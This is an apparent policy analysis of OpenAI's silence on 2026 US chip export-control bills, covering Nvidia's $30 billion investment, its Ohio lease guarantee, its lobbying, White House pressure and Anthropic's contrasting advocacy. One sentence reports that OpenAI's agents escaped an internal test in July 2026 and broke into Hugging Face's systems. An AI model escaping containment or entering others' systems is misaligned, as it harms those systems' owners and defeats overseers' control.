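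OpenAI also secured 3 gigawatts of inference capacity and 2 gigawatts of training capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the successors to Blackwell, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion in New Funding to Fuel Global AI Scaling*. Together, these 5 gigawatts are half the amount in the letter of intent.

Nvidia may not have paid the $30 billion all at once. Its accounts show that it added a net $17.9 billion to its holdings in private companies between late January and late April, and another $13.1 billion in the following three months. The first figure is too small to include the whole OpenAI investment, unless Nvidia recorded some of it elsewhere. On 26 July, Nvidia still had $25 billion of promised investments to make in AI developers and other private companies. It didn't name the companies, but if some of this money was for OpenAI, OpenAI was still waiting for it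 during the months when it was supposedly going quiet.

### How the Ohio guarantee works

In the third deal, announced in August, OpenAI (2026) agreed to secure about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the PORTS-Pike campus, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will build and run the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI’s Ohio data*, note that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the company some months earlier.

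SB Energy has to borrow heavily to build on this scale, and lenders want to know that the tenant will pay rent for two decades. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that OpenAI was still losing money and had no investment-grade credit rating. Under the guarantee, OpenAI still pays the rent, but it is acceptable as a tenant because Nvidia, a richer company, has promised to help if the payments stop.

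The version that Nvidia agreed to is a "residual value guaranty", which covers what remains of the landlord's loss after it has tried to find a new tenant or buyer. Nvidia published the form of the contract with its August filing. The process goes roughly like this:

1. SB Energy finishes a data centre and OpenAI's lease begins. The guarantee for that building normally takes effect at this point.
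2. OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to make its payments, and SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to do so.
3. SB Energy notifies Nvidia, which has a set period to check the claim and must pay certain costs while it does.
4. Nvidia can take over the lease itself, ask SB Energy to find another tenant, have the property put up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also delay the decision for up to a year if it keeps paying some of the costs.
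5. If SB Energy still has a loss that the guarantee covers, Nvidia pays it, up to a limit.
6. Nvidia can then claim the money back from OpenAI.

Nvidia blacked out the formula for the covered loss. State of AI, working from Nvidia's first disclosure of the deal, describes the loss as the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what the landlord recovers from a new lease or a sale.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the guaranteed value of one data centre is $10 billion when the lease begins. (The real average is about $11.7 billion, because the $105 billion cap covers nine phases.) OpenAI pays rent for several years, and the guaranteed value falls to $7 billion. Then it stops paying, and SB Energy looks for a replacement:

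| Value recovered from a new tenant or buyer | Payment by Nvidia | SB Energy's total |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | Nothing | $8 billion |
| $4 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Nothing | $7 billion | $7 billion |

SB Energy and its lenders are protected down to $7 billion, and Nvidia takes the loss below that. The actual contract is more complicated, partly because Nvidia may also have to pay some running costs.

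OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but State of AI argues that the promise is worth least when Nvidia needs it, since a company that can't pay its rent probably can't repay its guarantor. This is mostly right, though OpenAI might miss payments during a temporary cash shortage and recover later, and creditors often get something back from a bankrupt company. Nvidia would still be unwise to count on full repayment.

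Nvidia's chance of finding another tenant would also depend on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI had simply managed its money badly, other AI companies might be eager to take over a working data centre. If demand for AI had collapsed, they would be cutting back too, and the outcome in the last row of the table would become much more likely. State of AI considers this a more serious risk than the size of the cap suggests. No one has yet had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of this size.

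Investors had worried about a larger commitment. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion, according to Hong (2026) in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower than*. Hong writes that the deal raises the question of whether Nvidia is creating artificial demand for its own chips. Huang answered that OpenAI would pay the lease. That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but it doesn't address the worry that the project might never have found lenders without Nvidia's help.

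### Who loses if the chips lose value

The guarantee covers the costs of the data centres, their electricity and the transmission lines, but not the chips, which may become outdated several times during a 20-year lease. Huang presents this as an advantage because OpenAI can install each new generation of chips while keeping the building and the power supply.

Whoever owns the chips will therefore take the first loss if their value falls. If OpenAI buys them, it takes that loss, and any of its lenders that accepted the chips as security are also at risk. If an investment fund buys the chips and leases them to OpenAI, the fund depends on the lease payments to cover the drop in value. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in August that the companies had not yet settled the financing structure. State of AI cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report of separate talks about financing as much as $350 billion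 of processors for the site.

Nvidia could still take on some of this risk under another contract. In August it signed preliminary agreements with investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Nvidia told shareholders that it might support the residual value of some projects, within limits and at its discretion. Such support could cover used chips, but Nvidia has announced nothing similar for the processors in Ohio.

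A fall in chip prices could also affect the guarantee indirectly. If chips lost value because better chips had replaced them, the building would still be useful. But if they lost value because demand for compute had fallen, the building would also be worth less, and OpenAI would be more likely to default. If it did, Nvidia would be paying SB Energy while losing chip sales.

### How much leverage Nvidia has

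Nvidia can't easily use the signed guarantee to punish OpenAI for supporting a bill. SB Energy is relying on the contract, and Nvidia said the guarantee would end upon events such as OpenAI having a good credit rating or the lease ending. The published terms on default and termination don't cover lobbying, but Nvidia blacked out three of the events that would end the guarantee.

OpenAI wants about 8 gigawatts at the Ohio site, but Nvidia has guaranteed the leases for only the first 4.25. Nvidia has an option to support about 3.8 more, at its own discretion. OpenAI might be able to finance the rest without Nvidia, especially if it gets a good credit rating first. But in the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's pending decision gave OpenAI a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

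Ordinary chip sales give Nvidia more immediate leverage. When demand for its processors exceeds supply, Nvidia decides which customers get them first, and it could make OpenAI wait a few more months without breaking a contract or explaining why. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also plans to change its prices in the financial year that begins in early 2027, and a large buyer would want to be on good terms with Nvidia when negotiating. None of this is evidence that Nvidia has used its power over supply or prices for political purposes, but OpenAI's executives could see the risk of antagonizing Nvidia without being threatened.

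OpenAI has other suppliers. Amazon agreed in February to provide 2 gigawatts of capacity on its own Trainium chips, as part of a deal that would add $100 billion to OpenAI's spending on Amazon's cloud over eight years, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI had also announced large chip agreements with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025. These deals weaken Nvidia's position over several years, but they help OpenAI less in a near-term dispute, because new data centres take time to build and engineers have to adapt software before it runs well on a different chip. OpenAI also can't freely install the alternatives in Ohio, because Nvidia's exclusive right there has only limited exceptions.

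State of AI reports that Huang has put OpenAI's existing and planned use of Nvidia systems at about 12 gigawatts, rising to about 16 if Nvidia supports the rest of the Ohio site. The Amazon agreement is much smaller. OpenAI is diversifying but still plans to depend heavily on Nvidia for years.

Nvidia also depends on OpenAI. Huang estimated that each generation of systems in Ohio could bring Nvidia between $150 billion and $200 billion in revenue, while its licensed H200 sales to China were earning less than $1 billion a quarter. At least in the short run, Nvidia would risk more than it stood to gain by annoying OpenAI to protect a market that Beijing has largely closed, though Nvidia may see the Chinese market as worth far more if it reopens.

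Nvidia also estimated in its filing that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in exactly those words.

However, Nvidia probably needs OpenAI less than it did. In its August results statement, Nvidia said that one AI lab had been driving construction a year earlier and that several were now doing so. About half of its data-centre business came from customers other than the giant cloud companies, or hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Its data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. With demand this strong, Nvidia could sell chips meant for OpenAI to someone else almost at once.

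The balance of leverage may shift again, this time toward OpenAI, when the Ohio leases begin in 2028. Until then, Nvidia can put pressure on OpenAI without much financial risk to itself. Afterwards, Nvidia will be guaranteeing OpenAI's rent, and withholding chips would make an expensive default more likely. Nvidia's leverage was therefore probably close to its peak in the autumn of 2026, when Congress was deciding on chip controls.

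### Did Nvidia ask OpenAI to keep quiet?

Nothing in the companies' announcements, Nvidia's filing or the accounts of the Politico report discussed so far shows that Nvidia asked OpenAI to stay silent. Stan lists the investment and the Ohio guarantee as reasons OpenAI "may be holding back", but this is an inference from the company's interests. The lobbyist who told Politico that OpenAI had got "the message" was talking about the president, not Nvidia.

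The Information wrote about Nvidia's "soft power" over its customers, a phrase that normally means influence without orders or threats. The Slack exchange that opens the article doesn't show a request from Nvidia, and it is unknown whether anyone made one privately.

OpenAI may have stayed silent without Nvidia asking it to. It knew what its supplier thought of the bills and could have decided by itself that endorsing them wasn't worth the trouble. This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove. It would leave no letter, meeting or phone call to look for, so the order of events is a better test.

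Altman expressed his doubts about controls in August 2025, about five weeks before the letter of intent. The two companies may already have been negotiating, so this doesn't rule out Nvidia's influence. But in June 2026, more than three months after Nvidia invested $30 billion, OpenAI publicly asked the government to strengthen export controls. Its main policy post of September, published about three weeks after the Ohio announcement, didn't mention them. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had privately told lawmakers by mid-November that it supported tighter controls. Nvidia still had the option on the rest of the Ohio site at the time. The deals may have made OpenAI slower or more discreet, but they didn't stop it from taking a position that Nvidia opposed.

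## Nvidia's lobbying, the White House and the 2025 bill that failed

The lobbyist whom Politico quoted in October 2026 attributed OpenAI's silence to the president, not to Nvidia. Stan similarly suggested that OpenAI, more than Anthropic, now seemed to follow Trump's policy goals. The Trump and Nvidia explanations overlap, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a friend of Trump, and the White House had already helped Nvidia defeat one chip bill, the GAIN AI Act of 2025.

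### What the GAIN AI Act required

The bill would not have banned sales to China, but it would have put American buyers first in the queue. It covered the H20 because of that chip's fast memory. Suppose Nvidia wanted a licence to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese company. Under the standalone version of November 2025, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), Nvidia would have had to:

1. publish a notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips;
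2. give preference to any American buyer who wanted some or all of them and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days;
3. certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the H20, or for a comparable chip that used much the same production process or supplies;
4. certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing production capacity for American buyers, over the next year;
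5. certify that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

BIS would have had to refuse any application without these certifications.

The first two steps would probably have done little more than delay Nvidia's sales to China, since most American AI companies wanted better chips than the H20. The backlog test was a more serious threat to those sales. If a Blackwell chip counted as "comparable" to an H20, any unfilled American order for Blackwells could have blocked sales to China, and Nvidia had more orders than it could fill.

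The sponsors softened the bill during the autumn. Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren had offered an earlier text, the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), as an amendment to the defence bill in September. It included a non-binding statement that the Commerce Department should deny licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The November version dropped that statement and counted an order as backlog only if the buyer had documented it and Nvidia could not deliver within normal lead times.

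The November text also let large technology companies send chips to most countries without a licence. Banks put nearly the same "trusted United States person" exemption in the AI OVERWATCH Act the following April.

### The argument about shortages

The case for the bill depended on whether selling chips to China left fewer for American companies. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought it plainly did. He told Transformer, in *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, that since 2022 buyers outside China had wanted every Nvidia chip TSMC could make. Nvidia replied that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other products.

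Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, doubted this because Nvidia used the same factories and components for both kinds of chip. The policy analyst Paul Triolo defended Nvidia better. He argued that a wait of several months may be normal for such complicated equipment, and that a shortage of rented computing time doesn't prove that Nvidia is short of chips to sell. The November definition of a backlog partly addressed his argument, since an order with an ordinary waiting time would no longer count.

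The administration worried more about foreign buyers, arguing that the paperwork would push them toward other suppliers, especially Chinese ones, according to *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, by the law firm Mintz. A critique from Brookings instead recommended protecting the American lead with more clean power for data centres and policies to attract AI engineers. Those measures would help, but they would not stop Chinese companies from buying chips during a shortage, and Congress could have adopted them alongside the bill.

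### Who supported the bill

Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, and officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Anthropic also backed the bill, while Meta and Google had taken no position. The report does not mention OpenAI.

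OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Transformer found that autumn that no major frontier AI company had published a formal statement about it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the companies were afraid of Nvidia: "They can move you to the back of the line." OpenAI may have spoken to congressional staff privately, as Amazon did, which would fit the aide's later remark that OpenAI's people "were with us".

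OpenAI's silence on chip controls began before 2026. In 2025 it did not publicly endorse the GAIN AI Act, even though that bill would have benefited OpenAI more than any of the later ones, because it would have given American buyers first claim on chips that OpenAI badly needed. The bill also paired limits on China with easier exports elsewhere, much as OpenAI had proposed in March 2025. Some of the pressures on OpenAI in 2026, such as government review of new models, did not yet exist in the autumn of 2025. But the White House already opposed the bill, and OpenAI had just announced its first investment deal with Nvidia.

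### How the bill left the defence package

In October 2025 the Senate passed the measure in a managers' package of noncontroversial amendments to the defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). But David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had been urging senators to remove it since September.

House members introduced their own version on 30 October, hours after Trump said he had discussed Nvidia's processors with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). By 19 November the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined Sacks's effort. Officials were calling important members, including the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, to tell them to oppose the bill, four sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025).

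Huang came to Washington on 3 December to meet Trump and congressional leaders. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that he called the decision to leave the bill out "wise" that day and said the bill was even more harmful than the AI Diffusion Rule. His visit was probably not decisive, since the White House had been working against the bill for more than two months. On 8 December, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales.

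The bill's backers in the Senate included Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the chairman and senior Democrat of the Armed Services Committee, who help negotiate the final defence bill. Even with their support and that of Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, the bill failed against opposition from the White House and House leaders. OpenAI could have concluded, with little fear involved, that endorsing another chip bill in 2026 would annoy both the president and Nvidia without getting the bill passed.

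### What Nvidia spent

Nvidia increased its federal lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its number of lobbyists from 4 to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), using an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the 2025 total at $6 million.

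Eastland reports that Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat his bill, the GAIN AI Act. That is roughly what Nvidia spent on all its lobbying for the year, and disclosures do not show how much went on the bill. Nvidia's filing for the last quarter of 2025, quoted by Quiver Quantitative, also lists the Chip Security Act, quantum computing, energy and workforce development. Chip exports were clearly a priority, but $5 million is an upper estimate of what Nvidia spent on the GAIN AI Act.

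Nvidia also had help from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, sits on the association's board. A former official there told CBS that Nvidia would not let the group even acknowledge the government's national security concerns. Nvidia called Teter "forthright" and his exchanges respectful.

By the middle of 2026 Nvidia was no longer far ahead of the AI developers in lobbying spending. The figures for April to June come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and those for July to September from Infobae. The last column follows the account of the filings in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*:

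| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Export controls among the reported topics, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million | Yes, in the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million | No |

Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the comparison is rough. The last column is more useful. In the three months before Politico's story, OpenAI reportedly lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity assessments of its models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. This strengthens the case that its lobbyists were doing little on the chip bills, though "safety oversight" is broad enough to include them.

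Spending is also a poor measure of influence. Two people familiar with Teter's calls told CBS that he sometimes phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, several times a day. The association's political fund gave Republican congressman Michael McCaul $11,000 over ten years, more than it gave any other member, yet McCaul spoke against selling chips to China at a House hearing in January 2026.

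### Nvidia's campaign against the 2026 bills

The public fight over the AI OVERWATCH Act began in mid-January 2026, days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it. Sacks endorsed a post attacking the bill, and the right-wing activist Laura Loomer told followers to "Kill the bill", according to Axios (2026). Nvidia said the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors.

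Many other conservative influencers posted similar attacks. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* points out that two of the posts spelled "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, which suggests that the writers had copied a common text. Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, accused the influencers of taking money to repeat Nvidia's talking points. The Daily Caller News Foundation notes that there is no direct evidence of a paid campaign. Someone probably circulated a draft, but the typo doesn't show who. The committee approved the bill almost unanimously anyway.

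That same month, Nvidia also used its access to the president in licence talks. Officials had proposed conditions for H200 sales to China, including a requirement that sellers know who a buyer's cloud customers were before shipping. Teter called this requirement a "poison pill" on a call with more than a dozen officials. He said he had been with Trump and Huang when they discussed the matter, and that Trump "wants this to go fast". The account comes from a Semafor investigation, which one of its reporters excerpts in Obsolete's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. BIS answered that it was "completely routine" to discuss licence conditions with an applicant.

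Companies often negotiate licence terms, as BIS says, but their lawyers less often tell officials what the president wants. If the account is accurate, officials who resisted Nvidia had to consider whether they were also resisting Trump. A company thinking about endorsing a chip bill would have had to consider the same thing.

Huang's access continued through the year. He joined a White House advisory council on AI, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other executives. In late September he sat at the head table with Trump during a state dinner for Xi. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* relays a 29 September Politico report that Nvidia and its rival AMD were asking the administration to press Congress over the chip provisions in the defence bill. The companies mainly objected to the AI OVERWATCH Act and also wanted changes to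 the Chip Security Act.

Huang did not always get what he wanted. In 2025 he asked Trump to bring up AI chip sales with Xi, but other officials objected and blocked the idea, according to Axios. The Senate had also put all three bills in its managers' package in July, despite Nvidia's lobbying. But Politico's Okun wrote in *Where the Nvidia saga goes next* that Huang's ties to Trump and Lutnick had "previously forestalled" efforts in Congress to restrict chip exports. The GAIN AI Act is the clearest example of an effort that was forestalled.

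### What OpenAI needed from the administration

OpenAI had several reasons to avoid a quarrel with the White House in 2026. The most urgent was that it needed the government's permission to release its models, in practice if not in law. In early June, OpenAI said it would comply with Trump's order on voluntary model reviews (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). According to Semafor, the White House asked OpenAI later that month to limit the release of its next model to users the government had approved.

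A company can refuse a request, but a delay of even a few weeks is expensive because an AI model loses commercial value quickly as competitors release better ones. OpenAI was also planning to go public, and a dispute that kept its newest product off the market would have worried investors.

OpenAI's building plans also depended on the government. In its October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) estimated that over five years its American data centres would need about 20 percent of the country's existing workers in some skilled trades. It also wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025).

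OpenAI then had new reasons to want sympathetic regulators. In July 2026 its agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, later demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy.

These needs gave OpenAI something to lose, but they are not evidence that anyone threatened to take it away. They would also have given OpenAI reason to be cautious on almost every subject, so they cannot by themselves explain why it would avoid chip bills in particular.

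### What conflict with the government cost Anthropic

OpenAI could see from Anthropic, its closest competitor, how damaging a dispute with the government might become. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that it must be able to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not decide which military operations were acceptable. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. It also raised the dispute with members of Congress, according to Axios's summary of its first-quarter lobbying disclosure.

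The second dispute began in June. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and withdrew it by Friday, after BIS sent the company an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without publicly changing the rules. This one restricted access by people abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic cut off all users, perhaps because it could not quickly check their nationalities.

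The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the model was safe to release, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. A White House spokesman described the restriction as part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security. The immediate cause seems to have been a concern about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and a call to the administration from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, though its host said at the time that the reasons were still unclear.

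Neither dispute was about selling chips to China, and there is no evidence that the government acted because Anthropic supported chip controls. But the June letter came from the bureau that licenses Nvidia's chips, and it took a leading model off the market within days. After that, OpenAI had good reason to take a White House request about its next release seriously, even one without legal force.

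Anthropic's experience can also support the opposite conclusion, that a company could have two disputes with the administration, support bills the White House opposed, and still be invited there. Anthropic kept lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act that summer, and on 29 September its executives joined those of OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to promise internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the pledge "morally binding".

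### Facts that fit the explanation badly

The White House had input into the bills. Mast said in January that he had based the committee's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, even while Sacks was attacking it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by 11 November the White House had added language about Chinese use of overseas data centres, and officials had given technical feedback on the MATCH Act. The administration had still not endorsed any of the bills.

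Officials often give technical help on bills they dislike, because they will have to carry them out if they pass, so the help does not mean the administration supported these bills. But it did give OpenAI a safe way to back them. The company could have praised the administration's contributions and asked Congress to finish the work.

Trump had repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, although in 2025 he had also suggested he might allow a weaker version. The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act largely matched his stated policy, but his allies objected to letting Congress decide. One told Axios in January that the bill would take foreign policy away from the president and give it to whichever party controlled Congress. OpenAI could therefore agree with Trump about Blackwell and still offend the White House by asking Congress to make the ban law.

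The administration was also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pushing for tighter limits while Trump courted Xi and other advisers resisted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks* describes how, for much of the year, the government delayed or toned down measures that might anger Beijing to protect the truce that followed China's limits on rare earths. OpenAI would have had a powerful ally in Bessent, but in October, shortly after Xi's visit to Washington and with another summit due in November, Trump had a strong personal interest in keeping the subject quiet.

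OpenAI did press the administration for tough action against China on another issue. That summer, officials debated sanctions and trade bans against Chinese developers of open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for restrictions, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Huang publicly opposed them. One OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). So OpenAI would oppose Nvidia when its own market was at stake, or at least it did a few weeks before the two companies announced the Ohio guarantee. However, it was asking the administration to use its existing powers rather than asking Congress to remove some of them.

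OpenAI's call for mandatory safety rules is harder to reconcile with the lobbyist's remark. Its June policy paper had already departed from the White House on AI safety, according to the headline of Farrell (2026), *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*. In September, Lehane asked Congress for binding national rules, while Trump preferred voluntary promises. OpenAI was openly disagreeing with the president's approach on a subject where the government had just shown that it could hurt an AI company. If OpenAI had no appetite to challenge Trump at all, it would have kept quiet about safety rules too.

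The lobbyist's explanation still holds in a narrower form. Safety rules were OpenAI's main business in Washington, and a national law might have spared it from differing state laws, so a disagreement over them could be worth the risk. Endorsing the chip bills offered OpenAI less and would have set it against both Trump's diplomacy with Xi and his friendship with Huang. But keeping quiet had a political downside too. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that by 2 October AI executives were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. Leading Democrats wanted the chip bills to pass.

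## Anthropic, the trade association and the choice to speak or stay silent

Anthropic had many of OpenAI's reasons for caution. It was a large Nvidia customer, it was preparing to go public, and it had already been through two disputes with the government that year. It still supported the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. OpenAI stayed in the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), but Anthropic left in September 2026 because the trade association was trying to stop all three bills, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*.

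### Anthropic's campaign for chip controls

Anthropic took positions on particular chips well before the 2026 bills. In March 2025, the month OpenAI asked for strict controls on China, Semafor noted that Anthropic's support for stronger controls set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia. In July 2025, after the Trump administration let H20 sales resume, Anthropic objected publicly and named the chip. It argued that the sales would give China something it could not make for itself, because Huawei could not produce enough processors and no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

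On 2 December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security asked the administration to refuse H200 sales, six days before Trump announced that he would allow them. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, also urged a Senate subcommittee to align allied limits on chipmaking equipment with American ones, cut Chinese factories off from foreign servicing, and stop Chinese companies from renting compute abroad. Most of these ideas appeared in the AI OVERWATCH or MATCH Acts, which reached Congress later, so Anthropic only had to compare the bills with recommendations it had already published.

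Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for China chip controls to senators in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* reports that he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then spoke privately with Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat. Warren told reporters afterwards that she and Jim Banks would introduce a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. She also planned to join Tom Cotton's bill on tracking chips.

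The headline gives Amodei more credit than the article supports. Warren had co-sponsored the GAIN AI Act the year before and described the new bill as a reworking of it, so she needed no persuading. The Republicans Axios quoted were less forthcoming. Thom Tillis talked about whether Congress should override state AI laws, and Mike Rounds said that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed about sales to China but both wanted America to lead. The meetings show that Anthropic had access and used it, but not that it won over anyone who had doubts.

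### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic says it puts national security first. Chhabra's main example was its decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, which presumably cost it some revenue. Chip controls cost it nothing comparable, and like OpenAI it stood to gain if the controls held back cheaper Chinese models.

Amodei acknowledged part of this in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his goal. He also called for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for action against smuggling. He did not mention that these measures would hold back the same competitors.

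But commercial interest cannot explain why the two companies behaved differently, because OpenAI would have gained in much the same way. Nvidia's money does not fully explain it either. Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026) describes Nvidia as one of Anthropic's major backers, so Anthropic was campaigning against the wishes of a company that was both its investor and its supplier. Anthropic could do so more easily because it runs many of its models on chips designed at Amazon and Google, whereas OpenAI needed Nvidia's guarantee to finance the Ohio site.

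The companies' histories probably mattered too. Anthropic had argued publicly for controls for more than a year, so it would have embarrassed itself by going silent when Congress had bills to pass. It had also already fallen out with the administration, so another disagreement may have seemed less risky. OpenAI had no such record to defend, and speaking out could have damaged its better relations with the White House.

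### How ITI lost a member

ITI has about 80 member companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. It had helped Anthropic in March 2026 by sending a letter of concern when the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The letter did not name Anthropic but was plainly about it.

ITI had opposed chip bills since at least the previous autumn. In a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress, ITI (2025) called the GAIN AI Act "overly broad" and warned that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese manufacturers advertise their chips as free of tracking. ITI quoted an Axios article about warnings from OpenAI to show that Chinese developers were courting governments in poorer countries. It thus argued against new restrictions by citing the same fear of Chinese competition that OpenAI had used to argue for strict controls on China.

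In June 2026, ITI told the Senate Banking Committee that Congress should not fix export limits in law for years at a time, because nobody could foresee how the technology would develop (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). It also argued that a tracking requirement would feed unfounded foreign suspicions that Washington controls American technology remotely.

Flynn largely agreed with supporters of the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. He complained that companies in allied countries could sell China tools that American companies could not, and he wanted allies to adopt matching controls. He differed from the bill's supporters on what to do if allies refused. Flynn warned against broad unilateral measures, while the MATCH Act would impose American rules on foreign toolmakers if talks failed.

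He also cited cybersecurity programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of ITI members' work. So the association presented Anthropic as a member in the same testimony in which it attacked the Chip Security Act, a bill Anthropic's lobbyists were discussing with Congress that quarter.

The break came after the Senate put all three bills in its July package for the defence bill. Shortly before senators were due back from summer recess on 14 September, ITI wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees and asked them to remove the bills. ITI argued that the bills would weaken America's position in world markets and called an 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". That period almost certainly refers to the ban on Blackwell-class chips, though Axios describes it as the time Congress would have to review licences.

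Anthropic ended its membership the following week. ITI replied that Anthropic had left because of a "broad consensus" among members that the three bills should not go into the defence bill. Its spokesperson added that members were "aligned" in believing the bills would undermine American technology.

### What OpenAI's membership proves

Companies join trade associations to share the cost of lobbying and to avoid putting their own names on every unpopular request. An association's staff typically draft a letter, send it to members who follow the subject, and revise it until nobody objects strongly. A chipmaker with billions of dollars at stake will read the draft closely. A company that cares less about the subject, or has reasons to avoid it, may not reply, and the staff can still count it as part of the consensus.

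An association can therefore lobby for a position that a member has never stated. OpenAI might have approved ITI's September letter, ignored it, or objected and been outvoted. In its statement to Axios, ITI did not name any company that had endorsed the letter.

ITI noted in a footnote to its 2025 letter that the text reflects members' collective opinions and "not the position of any one company". Amazon privately backed the GAIN AI Act, so at least one member disagreed with the letter. Amazon was still a member of ITI the following March.

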